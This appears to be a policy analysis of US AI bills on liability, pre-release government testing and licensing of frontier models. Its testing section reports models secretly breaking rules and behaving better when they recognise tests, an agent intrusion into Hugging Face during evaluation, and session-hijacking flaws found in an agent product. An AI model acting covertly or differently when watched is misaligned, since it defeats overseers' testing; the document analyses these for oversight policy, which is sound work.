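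This reply works for common accidents, which produce many cases, but not for rare disasters such as AI-assisted pandemics, which would give courts too few cases to work out what protection is reasonable. Even common harms may produce few precedents if companies settle, as Character.AI did. For catastrophic risks, a regulator would have to decide most of what counts as reasonable protection, using test results and near misses.

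The regulator would have to be specific too. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a reasonable data-security program, because the order didn't say what the company had to do. Under the workplace clause, the government has to identify a feasible way to reduce the hazard. Congress could write the same condition into an AI duty, so that the commerce secretary had to name the safeguard a developer left out before punishing the developer. That would answer much of the vagueness objection without putting a long list of technical rules in the statute.

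### The AI LEAD Act

On September 29, 2025, Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which relies on lawsuits rather than a regulator. Durbin argued in Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that letting victims sue would force AI companies to develop products with safety in mind. The Transparency Coalition, which supports the bill, pointed out in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* that product liability already covers car brakes and aspirin.

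Under the text, U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a developer would be liable for harm on any of four grounds:

- It failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise the developer made about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer took all possible care.

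Someone suing over a careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the risk. This could be very hard to prove for a fault in the model itself, because only a developer can afford another training run to show that different data would have produced a safer model. It would be much easier if the alternative were a simple outer safeguard, such as human approval of payments. The bill attaches this requirement to the first ground, so people might try to avoid it by suing on the fourth. The bill doesn't define "defective condition," so a court would have to decide whether that works.

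Other provisions favor the people suing. The definition of "design" includes the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviors, so a developer couldn't escape liability by saying it never intended the behavior. Harm includes financial and reputational injury, which would let the customer whose $200,000 was stolen sue. Breaking a safety regulation would automatically make the product defective with respect to the risk the regulation addressed, but obeying it wouldn't guarantee that the developer would win. Developers also couldn't use their terms of service to make people give up their rights or their choice of court.

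A business that used another company's AI system would be liable mainly if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business might have to pay instead. A small company that built its product on a foreign model would therefore take on a large risk.

The bill has no compute threshold, and its definition of AI covers nearly any software that makes predictions or recommendations, so the developer of a free spam filter would face the same four grounds for liability as OpenAI. Developers of open models would have particular difficulty. They wouldn't be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, but a change doesn't count as one if the developer could reasonably have anticipated it. People are well known to strip the safeguards from open models, so the exception may not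 cover that change.

The act would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises due process and fairness concerns about this. Congress can often impose civil liability retroactively if it says so clearly, as it does in this act. Retroactive suits could compensate families who have already lost a child, but they can't change how past products were designed. The sponsors could drop the provision without weakening the incentive Durbin described.

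### Blackburn's duty of care

Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft dated March 18, 2026, would create a duty of care. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from her office, summarizes it as a duty to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users in the design, development and operation of AI platforms. Private parties, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers on what appear to be the same four grounds as in the AI LEAD Act. The draft would also end Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post.

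Accounts of the duty's scope differ. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) describes it as a duty on AI developers to take reasonable steps against harms from design features. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes it as also covering companies that deploy AI. ArcaMax describes a narrower duty, on chatbot developers, to "exercise reasonable care" against "reasonably foreseeable" harms to users. This narrower duty might not cover the bill-paying agent.

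Both the summary and ArcaMax's account describe the duty as protecting users. As described, it would not cover people who aren't users, such as a hospital whose network an AI agent breaks into or someone infected with a pathogen that a model helped to design. They would have to rely on the draft's product liability provisions. The September talks, by contrast, focused on protecting the public from catastrophes rather than customers from everyday harms.

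| | September talks | AI LEAD Act | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Systems covered** | The most advanced models | Nearly all AI software | AI platforms; in one account, chatbots |
| **Harm covered** | Catastrophes | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm | Foreseeable harm to users, plus product liability claims |
| **Main enforcer** | Commerce secretary | Injured people and attorneys general | Injured people and attorneys general |
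| **Status** | No agreed bill | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

### Hartzog's argument against half measures

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued for duties of this kind before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 12, 2023. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) described transparency, bias correction, ethical principles and individual consent as worthwhile but inadequate "half measures", and he took the same view of audits and certifications used alone. People who know that an AI system is judging them may still have no power to change the result. He said that companies had turned procedural checks in privacy law into box-ticking while their harmful business models survived.

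His main example was facial recognition. Lawmakers and companies had responded to concerns about it with transparency, ethical principles and consent, while companies collected huge numbers of face images from the open web. Hartzog wanted duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, backed by strong liability rules. A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from serving itself at the expense of people who depend on its system, for instance by designing a companion chatbot to keep a lonely teenager talking. He also wanted Congress to ban some uses outright, including emotion recognition and fully automated hiring and firing. *Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, develops the argument at greater length.

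Hartzog's point about audits also applies to frontier models. An auditor can truthfully report that a developer followed its safety plan even if the plan was poor, whereas a duty of care gives courts and regulators a reason to ask whether the plan was good enough. His evidence is less conclusive, because many of the facial recognition measures were weak or voluntary, and their failure doesn't show that mandatory audits would fail. Enforcing a duty of care also requires information about what the developer knew, and audits are one way to get it. Hartzog accepted this and said that substantive duties could strengthen audits.

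He also asked Congress to remove the cost-benefit requirement from the FTC's power over unfair practices, because he thought it undervalued human wellbeing. Removing it is hard to combine with a duty of care, since courts judge reasonable care largely by weighing costs against risks. Bans avoid the problem, but Congress must decide in advance which uses to prohibit.

### The industry case against liability

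At the same hearing, Microsoft's witness said that companies like his were able and willing to fix problems within "hours and days." According to Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*, Hawley objected that this only corrects harm after the fact. Lawsuits also follow harm, but the prospect of one can change what a company does beforehand.

Opponents of broad liability argue that customers know more than developers about how they use a general model. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act on this reasoning in June 2025. The bill would protect developers who publish technical information about their models from many civil suits when professionals use those models to serve clients. Hartzog considered transparency inadequate on its own.

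Another worry is that lawsuits could shrink the AI industry, especially its smaller companies. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed product liability, although recession and a large supply of used planes also hurt sales. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later found that planes were less likely to crash once the exemption applied, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

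The aviation findings are good evidence that liability can make users careless, but they come from accidents that a pilot can often prevent. The victims of an AI-assisted attack can't protect themselves by using the product more carefully. The findings therefore support limits like Lummis's for professional users much better than a general shield for developers. Business opinion is also divided. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules in November.

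Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by two percentage points. It would prevent $2 billion in expected harm, so reasonable care requires it. But a developer with $20 billion in assets would reduce its own expected loss by only $400 million, so it would save money by leaving the safeguard out. The largest developers are worth far more than $20 billion, but a pandemic can cost trillions. Congress could require developers to carry insurance, as it does for nuclear plants, though insurers would have to price a risk that nobody can yet estimate well. A regulator that could require the safeguard in advance wouldn't have to rely on the developer's ability to pay.

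## Mandatory testing before release

A regulator that wants a developer to add a safeguard before release must first learn what the model can do. Several bills would require testing for that purpose, but "mandatory testing" can mean three different duties. Suppose a new model can write working code to shut down a regional power grid, and the right test would reveal this.

Under a duty to test, the developer must test the model itself, but it could still release the model if the tests revealed a danger. Under a duty to let the government test, officials would also learn of the danger, but the developer could still release the model. Under a duty to pass, the developer could not release the model until it had fixed the problem to the government's satisfaction.

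The leading developers already test for dangerous capabilities and publish many of the results, so a duty to test would mostly affect companies that do less. Hawley, Blumenthal and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would also require developers to let the government test their models. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would generally require a passing result.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

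Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on September 29, 2025, and Blackburn cosponsored it. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a testing program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies such a system would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed on request. That could include the code, training data, weights, the software that runs the model, and details of how the developer designed and trained it.

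Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, whether by publishing its weights or selling access. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident," partly by using red teams, which attack a system as a skilled adversary would. It would then send the developer a report on the risks and on safety measures.

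The bill sets no passing score. A developer that submitted everything required and received an alarming report could still release the model the next day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* therefore overstates the bill by referring to "pre-market approvals." Hawley's description of it as "pretty modest," quoted in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, is more accurate, at least for the program's first year.

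The later stages are more ambitious. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The program would also draw up options, including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of this, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Collecting results before writing permanent rules is sensible because it lowers the risk of putting a bad test into law.

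The drafting needs work, though. The duties would take effect immediately, so on a literal reading no developer could comply until the program existed, and the bill would ban every new frontier release for up to 90 days. The bill also sets no deadline for the department to finish a test, and it doesn't make clear whether to "participate" means handing over the files or waiting for the report. If it means waiting, a slow department could hold up a model indefinitely.

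The definition of an adverse incident is too broad to measure. It includes loss of control, which includes a system behaving contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 arguably qualifies. It also covers a significant erosion of healthy labor markets, which no laboratory test could detect because it depends on what thousands of employers do with the model.

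The bill would let the secretary propose a new definition, which Biometric Update describes as a way to keep the computing threshold current. The proposal would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution. That requires the same votes and presidential signature as any other law, so Congress could already change the threshold without a proposal from the secretary.

### Warner's bills

Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced his first testing bill on July 21, 2026, without cosponsors, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA spies on foreign communications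 and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

The NSA would share security guidance based on its tests, but the developer could ignore that guidance. Companies that run power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could still use a secure NSA facility to see how the new model affected their own systems. They could then fix weaknesses before the public release, even if no one had the power to delay or block it.

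Warner's July bill covers models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and models that somebody could modify to do so. It sets no computing threshold. Its criteria reflect the danger more closely than a threshold of 10^26 operations does, but a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until somebody tests it. A new board of officials and outside experts would develop a method for determining which models qualify.

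A developer that failed to give access would face fines of at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938. It could avoid them by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a warning. Only developers that keep their models on their own servers could use this option, because a model can't be withdrawn once its weights are published.

In September, Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). It would reportedly create an AI Safety Board and require developers to give access 45 days before release. If it requires only access, it is another duty to let the government test, with a longer wait before release. Warner asked the Senate on September 29 to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Cruz blocked it by objecting,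 according to Warner's office (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

Warner hadn't endorsed the bill that Cruz was negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he called it well-intentioned but said much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened. He wanted Congress to act beforehand, and said the most it could achieve in the short term was a set of safety protocols, perhaps modeled on Britain's.

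### Gottheimer's duty to pass

Gottheimer wants the government to test a new model and then say "This is OK" or "Make these changes," as he put it in CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*. He introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10 with Mike Lawler, New York Republican. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the procedure:

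1. Before releasing a covered model for the first time, or after substantially modifying it, the developer gives the NSA access to it. The developer also provides information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
2. The NSA has 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
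3. The developer can generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.
4. If the government misses its deadline, the developer can deploy the model anyway.

The fourth step protects developers from delays at the NSA. It also means that models are most likely to be released without a finished review when the agency is busiest, which may be when several developers are releasing powerful models at once.

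The third step leaves room for dispute over what the NSA may recommend. A developer can meet a condition to block one kind of request, but telling it to remove a skill that the model uses for many harmless tasks could amount to refusing permission to release the model. The law would then work much like a licensing requirement.

Cantwell's October framework would also require AI systems capable of catastrophic harm to pass independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The audits would verify that developers met standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and testing would continue after release. The framework is an outline without statutory text.

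### The voluntary route

The government already tests some models by agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the office now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

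That is good evidence that government testers can find problems a leading developer has missed, and that a developer may fix them without a legal order. It is weaker evidence for relying on agreements alone, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to quickly fix a security flaw that was cheap to fix. It might have responded differently to a finding that called for months of retraining.

Trump extended the voluntary approach in an executive order on June 2, 2026. He had postponed the order on May 21, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop benchmarks to decide which models count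 as frontier models. Developers may then give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners," who get it early to strengthen critical infrastructure. As MeriTalk notes, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Hawley supported the order but told Roll Call that he would make reviews mandatory.

Two months later Warner and four other Senate Democrats complained about how the administration had handled new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a release from Warner's office, describes the oversight as unpredictable and the standards for judging risk as opaque. This is the opposition's account, but it suggests why even a cooperative developer might accept a statute. A company that volunteers has little protection against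 changing demands, and a statute could hold the government to published criteria and a deadline.

On September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, and none of those three measures is a government test.

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would keep testing voluntary but establish CAISI in law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22, would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year, a fifth of the yearly amount in the House Republican bill that Vedomosti described. The center would have no power to regulate. It could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service pay rules, and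 it would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

The substitute would also bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave the center. Developers will share more if they don't expect officials to use the information against them. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots for a similar reason. But the clause has no exception for serious danger. If a developer's own files showed that it couldn't contain its agents, no regulator could rely on those files to order better containment. It is unclear whether the clause also covers the center's own test results, and Congress should settle that before passing it.

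| | Developer's duty | Tester | Timing | Can the government hold back a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S. 2938** | Let the government test | Energy Department | Before deployment; no set review period | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate |
| **Warner's July bill** | Let the government test | NSA | At least 21 days before release | Only if the developer denies access |
| **Gottheimer's bill** | Generally, pass | NSA | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Yes, unless it misses its deadline |
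| **June 2026 order** | None | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | No |
| **H.R. 9363** | None | CAISI under a new name | By agreement | No |

### What an evaluation can show

Tests are much better at revealing a reason to delay a model than at showing that it is safe. Testers who get a model to write working attack code know that it can, but if they fail, either the model lacks the ability or they may not have found the right approach. The same model can do much better with clearer instructions, more time or better software tools. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would have at most 60 days to find the right approach, while attackers could keep trying for as long as the model was in use.

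Another weakness of behavioral tests is that models can often detect when they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule it had been given. In their tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

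This makes the arithmetic of testing worse. Ruling out a failure rate of *p* already takes about 3/*p* clean tests. Now suppose the model recognizes a share *q* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing drops to (1 − *q*) × *p*, and the number of clean tests needed rises to:

3 / ((1 − *q*) × *p*)

If the model recognizes 90 percent of the tests as tests, the developer needs to run ten times as many to get the same number of unrecognized ones, and running more doesn't help if the model recognizes them all.

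Access to the weights gives testers some ways around this problem. They can retrain a copy of the model to bring out an ability it may be hiding, or examine its internal computations for signs that it has detected a test. They can't do either through an ordinary chat window. This is the best argument for the clauses in S. 2938 and Warner's July bill that let officials obtain the weights.

Measurements also go out of date. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. If Congress had written that test into a statute, it would have become unreliable for the most capable models, where testing mattered most. A statute can instead name the dangers and let an agency choose the tests, as Gottheimer's bill largely does.

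Some dangers won't show up in any test before release. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, wants Congress to combine tests before release with reports of harmful events afterward. S. 2938 has no permanent system for such reports, but Cantwell's framework would require developers to report serious failures.

Testing can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A law that requires more aggressive testing could lead to more such intrusions unless it also sets rules for containing the systems being tested. In a letter that ARI published, a coalition asks for models to be examined before developers use them internally as well as before release. S. 2938 partly meets this request. Its duty to take part covers developers that have only begun a training run, but its ban on deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

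### Delay, secrecy and expertise

Opponents of mandatory review argue that waiting for officials would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer that made four covered releases a year could have models under review for up to 240 days of that year. The real delay would be shorter, because the NSA could review a model while the developer ran its own tests and prepared the launch. The June order also suggests that the administration thinks up to 30 days of government access is tolerable, at least for volunteers. Gottheimer says he wants to deploy models safely and "win the race the right way," according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

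The delay is harder to defend for safety fixes. A developer might discover that its model was helping people attack hospitals, and retrain it to stop. If the change counted as a substantial modification, the developer could have to wait up to 60 days to release the safer version while the dangerous one stayed in use. The Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rules, could exempt urgent safety fixes from the delay and review them after release.

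A more serious objection is the risk of theft. A frontier model's weights are among its developer's most valuable assets, and every additional copy gives spies another target. The government has failed to protect sensitive material before. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. In 2017, criminals used a hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

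Testers could avoid most of the copying by working on the developer's own computers. Anthropic has promised a team of outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. S. 2938 doesn't specify where the tests should happen or how the department must protect the weights, but a short amendment could specify both. Some tests would still have to happen in a government facility, because the questions used to test a model on nuclear weapons design can themselves be secret.

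Gottheimer thinks the government must run the reviews because outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. That is a good argument for government involvement, but no single agency has all the expertise. The NSA knows a great deal about computer intrusion but would have to borrow biology specialists. It also breaks into foreign computers, so it might prefer to exploit a flaw that a model discovered than help fix it. The Energy Department runs nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but has less experience with consumer software. CAISI has worked with developers on such reviews the longest, but has the least legal power.

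The 15 special hires in H.R. 9363 would be a thin but workable testing staff for a handful of companies. Suppose five developers each submit four models or major updates a year, for 20 reviews in all. If each review takes 30 days, an average of 1.6 would be in progress at a time, with about nine hires for each. If each takes 60 days, the average would be 3.3, with between four and five hires for each.

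S. 2938 would be unworkable if a company published the weights of a model above the threshold. The bill treats anyone who substantially modifies such a model as a covered developer, so a graduate student who retrained a copy to translate medical records might have to join the Energy Department's program before sharing the result. Hundreds of people could face the same requirement within weeks. Congress could exempt modifications that use little computing, but removing a model's safeguards also takes little computing, and the department would most want to test copies without safeguards.

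## Licensing and approval of advanced models

Gottheimer's bill comes close to creating a license, which is government permission that an activity legally requires. Under a licensing rule, a developer can't legally release a model until an official approves it. Notification, registration and certification don't require that approval. A notification rule lets a developer release a model after telling an agency about it. A registration rule also requires the developer to appear on an official list, but the agency must add anyone who files a complete form. Certification is a statement that a product meets a standard, and sometimes the maker issues it, as carmakers do.

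A certification requirement would amount to licensing if Congress banned the sale of uncertified models and let only an agency issue certificates. S. 3312, which Senators Thune and Klobuchar introduced in November 2023, was milder: developers of "critical-impact" AI systems would have certified their own compliance with federal standards.

### The company, the training run or the release

A license to train applies earliest. It could prevent a dangerous model from being built, and officials would approve or reject the project before testing, when incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion can occur. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before training, so officials could judge only the developer's plans, security and record.

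A license to release a model lets officials examine the finished model, but it comes too late to prevent problems inside the developer's network before release. A company license covers how the developer manages risk. Officials can revoke it, which would threaten the whole business rather than one product. It is also the easiest kind to administer, because five developers need only five licenses however many models they release.

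| | Company | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawley-Blumenthal framework (2023)** | License, with some duties described as registration | No separate approval described | No separate approval described |
| **S. 5616 (2024)** | No license | No license | Allowed unless the government objects |
| **Khanna's plan (2026)** | Not described | License | License |
| **Sanders-Casar bill (2026)** | Federal charter | Only with federal authorization | Approval for each advanced model |

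### Altman, Marcus and the 2023 framework

At the May 2023 hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests models must pass before deployment, and independent auditors would check compliance. He suggested that the rules might cover models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

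Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a system reached a very large number of people, and an agency that could recall the system later. Montgomery disagreed with both men about the need for an AI regulator, according to SecurityWeek. Pillsbury lists Democratic senators Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican senator Lindsey Graham as supporting a federal AI agency.

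Hawley and Blumenthal published their framework in September 2023. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) says the framework covers "sophisticated general purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The first category leads to a design rule and the second to a sector rule. Under the second, a small company selling face-recognition locks could have needed a license even if it trained its model on one computer.

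Under the bipartisan framework, an independent oversight body would have run the licensing system and audited companies. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) describes a system that licenses developers on condition that they manage risks and comply with audits. Akin's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) describes a requirement to register with the body. The framework used both terms, but only a licensing body, not a registrar, could exclude a company that files every form but manages its risks badly.

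Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licensing for advanced models in high-risk uses when he testified on September 12, 2023, though he didn't think licensing alone would be enough. Microsoft had already proposed licenses for the most capable models and the data centers that run them, a requirement that would have applied to its own cloud business.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The testing bill that he and Hawley introduced two years later, S. 2938, would only have the Energy Department study licensing.

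In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. This was a change from 2023, when he proposed tests that a model would have to pass before it could be sold. Licensing only the company, rather than each model, would be compatible with his later view.

### S. 5616 and its review office

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced S. 5616 on December 19, 2024. The text, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have covered models above 10^26 operations that were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The bill, which also contained rules for sellers of chips and cloud computing, lapsed 15 days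 later when that Congress ended. It sets out this procedure:

1. The office designs a test of how much a model adds to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.
2. The developer runs the test, notifies the office in writing and sends it the results.
3. The under secretary in charge can begin a review, which must end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. The developer must supply any further material the office needs.
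4. Using a standard scoring guide, the under secretary decides whether the developer has reduced the risks enough.
5. If not, the under secretary can prohibit deployment, and must notify the developer within five days of completing the review and explain why.
6. The developer can request another review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Each can take up to 90 days.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

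The bill requires developers to notify the government and lets the government veto deployment, but it doesn't create a license, because a developer can proceed if the office does nothing. It also doesn't clearly require the developer to wait for the review. It bans deployment only of a model that the under secretary has already prohibited, so a developer could notify the office and publish the weights the next day. The commerce secretary could fix this by setting timelines in regulations, but the waiting period should be in the statute.

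The definition of a covered model has a similar flaw. It requires that the model be "accessible to users in the United States," which, read literally, excludes a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. A court might read the phrase more sensibly so that the review still applies to these models, but a short amendment would be safer.

The test itself is better designed, because the office would compare the model with a baseline of what a person could do without any covered frontier model. If a smaller open model already gave the same help with a toxin, the baseline would include that help, and the new model would not fail for providing it. The office would still have to decide how much additional help is too much.

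### Khanna, Sanders and Amodei in 2026

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for the Human Control Over AI Act on September 28, 2026. According to Khanna's summary, as reported by CNBC and relayed in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), a new agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside each developer would report to it. Developers would also need extensive liability insurance before release.

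Khanna's proposal would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards existed and the agency approved the self-improvement. According to the summary, the agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. That list omits Meta and any future competitor, so the bill would need a general definition of the companies it covers.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had proposed broader controls five days earlier. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Developers would then need a federal charter, as well as approval for each advanced model before release, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A company that broke the law could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology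 to be destroyed.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the House bill's threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. That would cover Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4. The article also says that nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. Unless the bill made an exception, a developer that found a dangerous fault in a model already in use couldn't retrain it.

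Amodei published an outline for legislation on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants independent safety tests, with government authority to block unsafe models, and risk assessments before developers train advanced models or use them internally. He also suggests that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. A rule limited to public release would not cover that use. The blocking power he proposes resembles the veto in S. 5616, whereas Khanna and Sanders would require permission in advance.

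The Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Trump opposes mandatory licensing, so any such bill would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

### The comparison with drug approval

Like Marcus, Lieu cites the FDA, comparing his AI Kill Switch Act with the agency's power to remove contaminated food from sale. That power applies after a product reaches the public, so drug approval, which is required before sale, is the closer precedent for a license.

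American drug law originally worked much like S. 5616. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the period. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. By the time the company withdrew the application, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug.

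The company had meanwhile given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, and the FDA identified 17 affected children in the United States. The law had controlled sales much better than testing. A license required only to release an AI model would have the same weakness, because it would not cover testing before release.

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years and roughly $1 billion to develop, including the cost of failures, though estimates vary widely. Most of that time and money goes into research and trials rather than FDA review. Once the FDA accepts an application, it aims to finish a standard review in 10 months, or six months for a priority drug. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. Such fees pay for much of the FDA's drug review staff, and Congress could fund the review of AI models the same way.

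Copying the drug review schedule would work badly for AI models because developers often replace a model within months, so a 10-month review could end after the model was obsolete. A general model also has no single purpose, and its developer keeps changing it. A drug is a fixed molecule for a stated disease, and researchers can test it by comparing patients who take it with patients who don't.

Drug approval and AI licensing also differ in what happens when a review misses a rare danger. If no one in a trial of 3,000 people has a particular side effect, the trial can rule out only that it affects more than about one patient in 1,000. The FDA can accept that limit because a rarer side effect harms patients one at a time, and doctors can report the first cases before many more people take the drug. But an AI model could cause a disaster the first time it fails, for example by helping one person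 start a pandemic.

### Whether a license would protect the largest developers

Townhall's *Ro Khanna Says You Can’t Trust Tech Billionaires* (2026), a conservative opinion column, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be best able to shape the rules under Khanna's approach and afford to comply with them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has made the related argument that differing state laws favor "deep-pocketed" companies, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*.

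The size of the problem depends on the threshold. At $2 an hour per H100 chip and the sustained speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million and a run of 10^25 about $14 million. If a license costs $15 million in lawyers, security and testing, it adds about 11 percent to the cost of the larger run and more than doubles the cost of the smaller one. The objection is therefore much stronger against the Sanders-Casar bill than against S. 5616. An agency could reduce the burden by basing fees on revenue and doing some of the tests itself.

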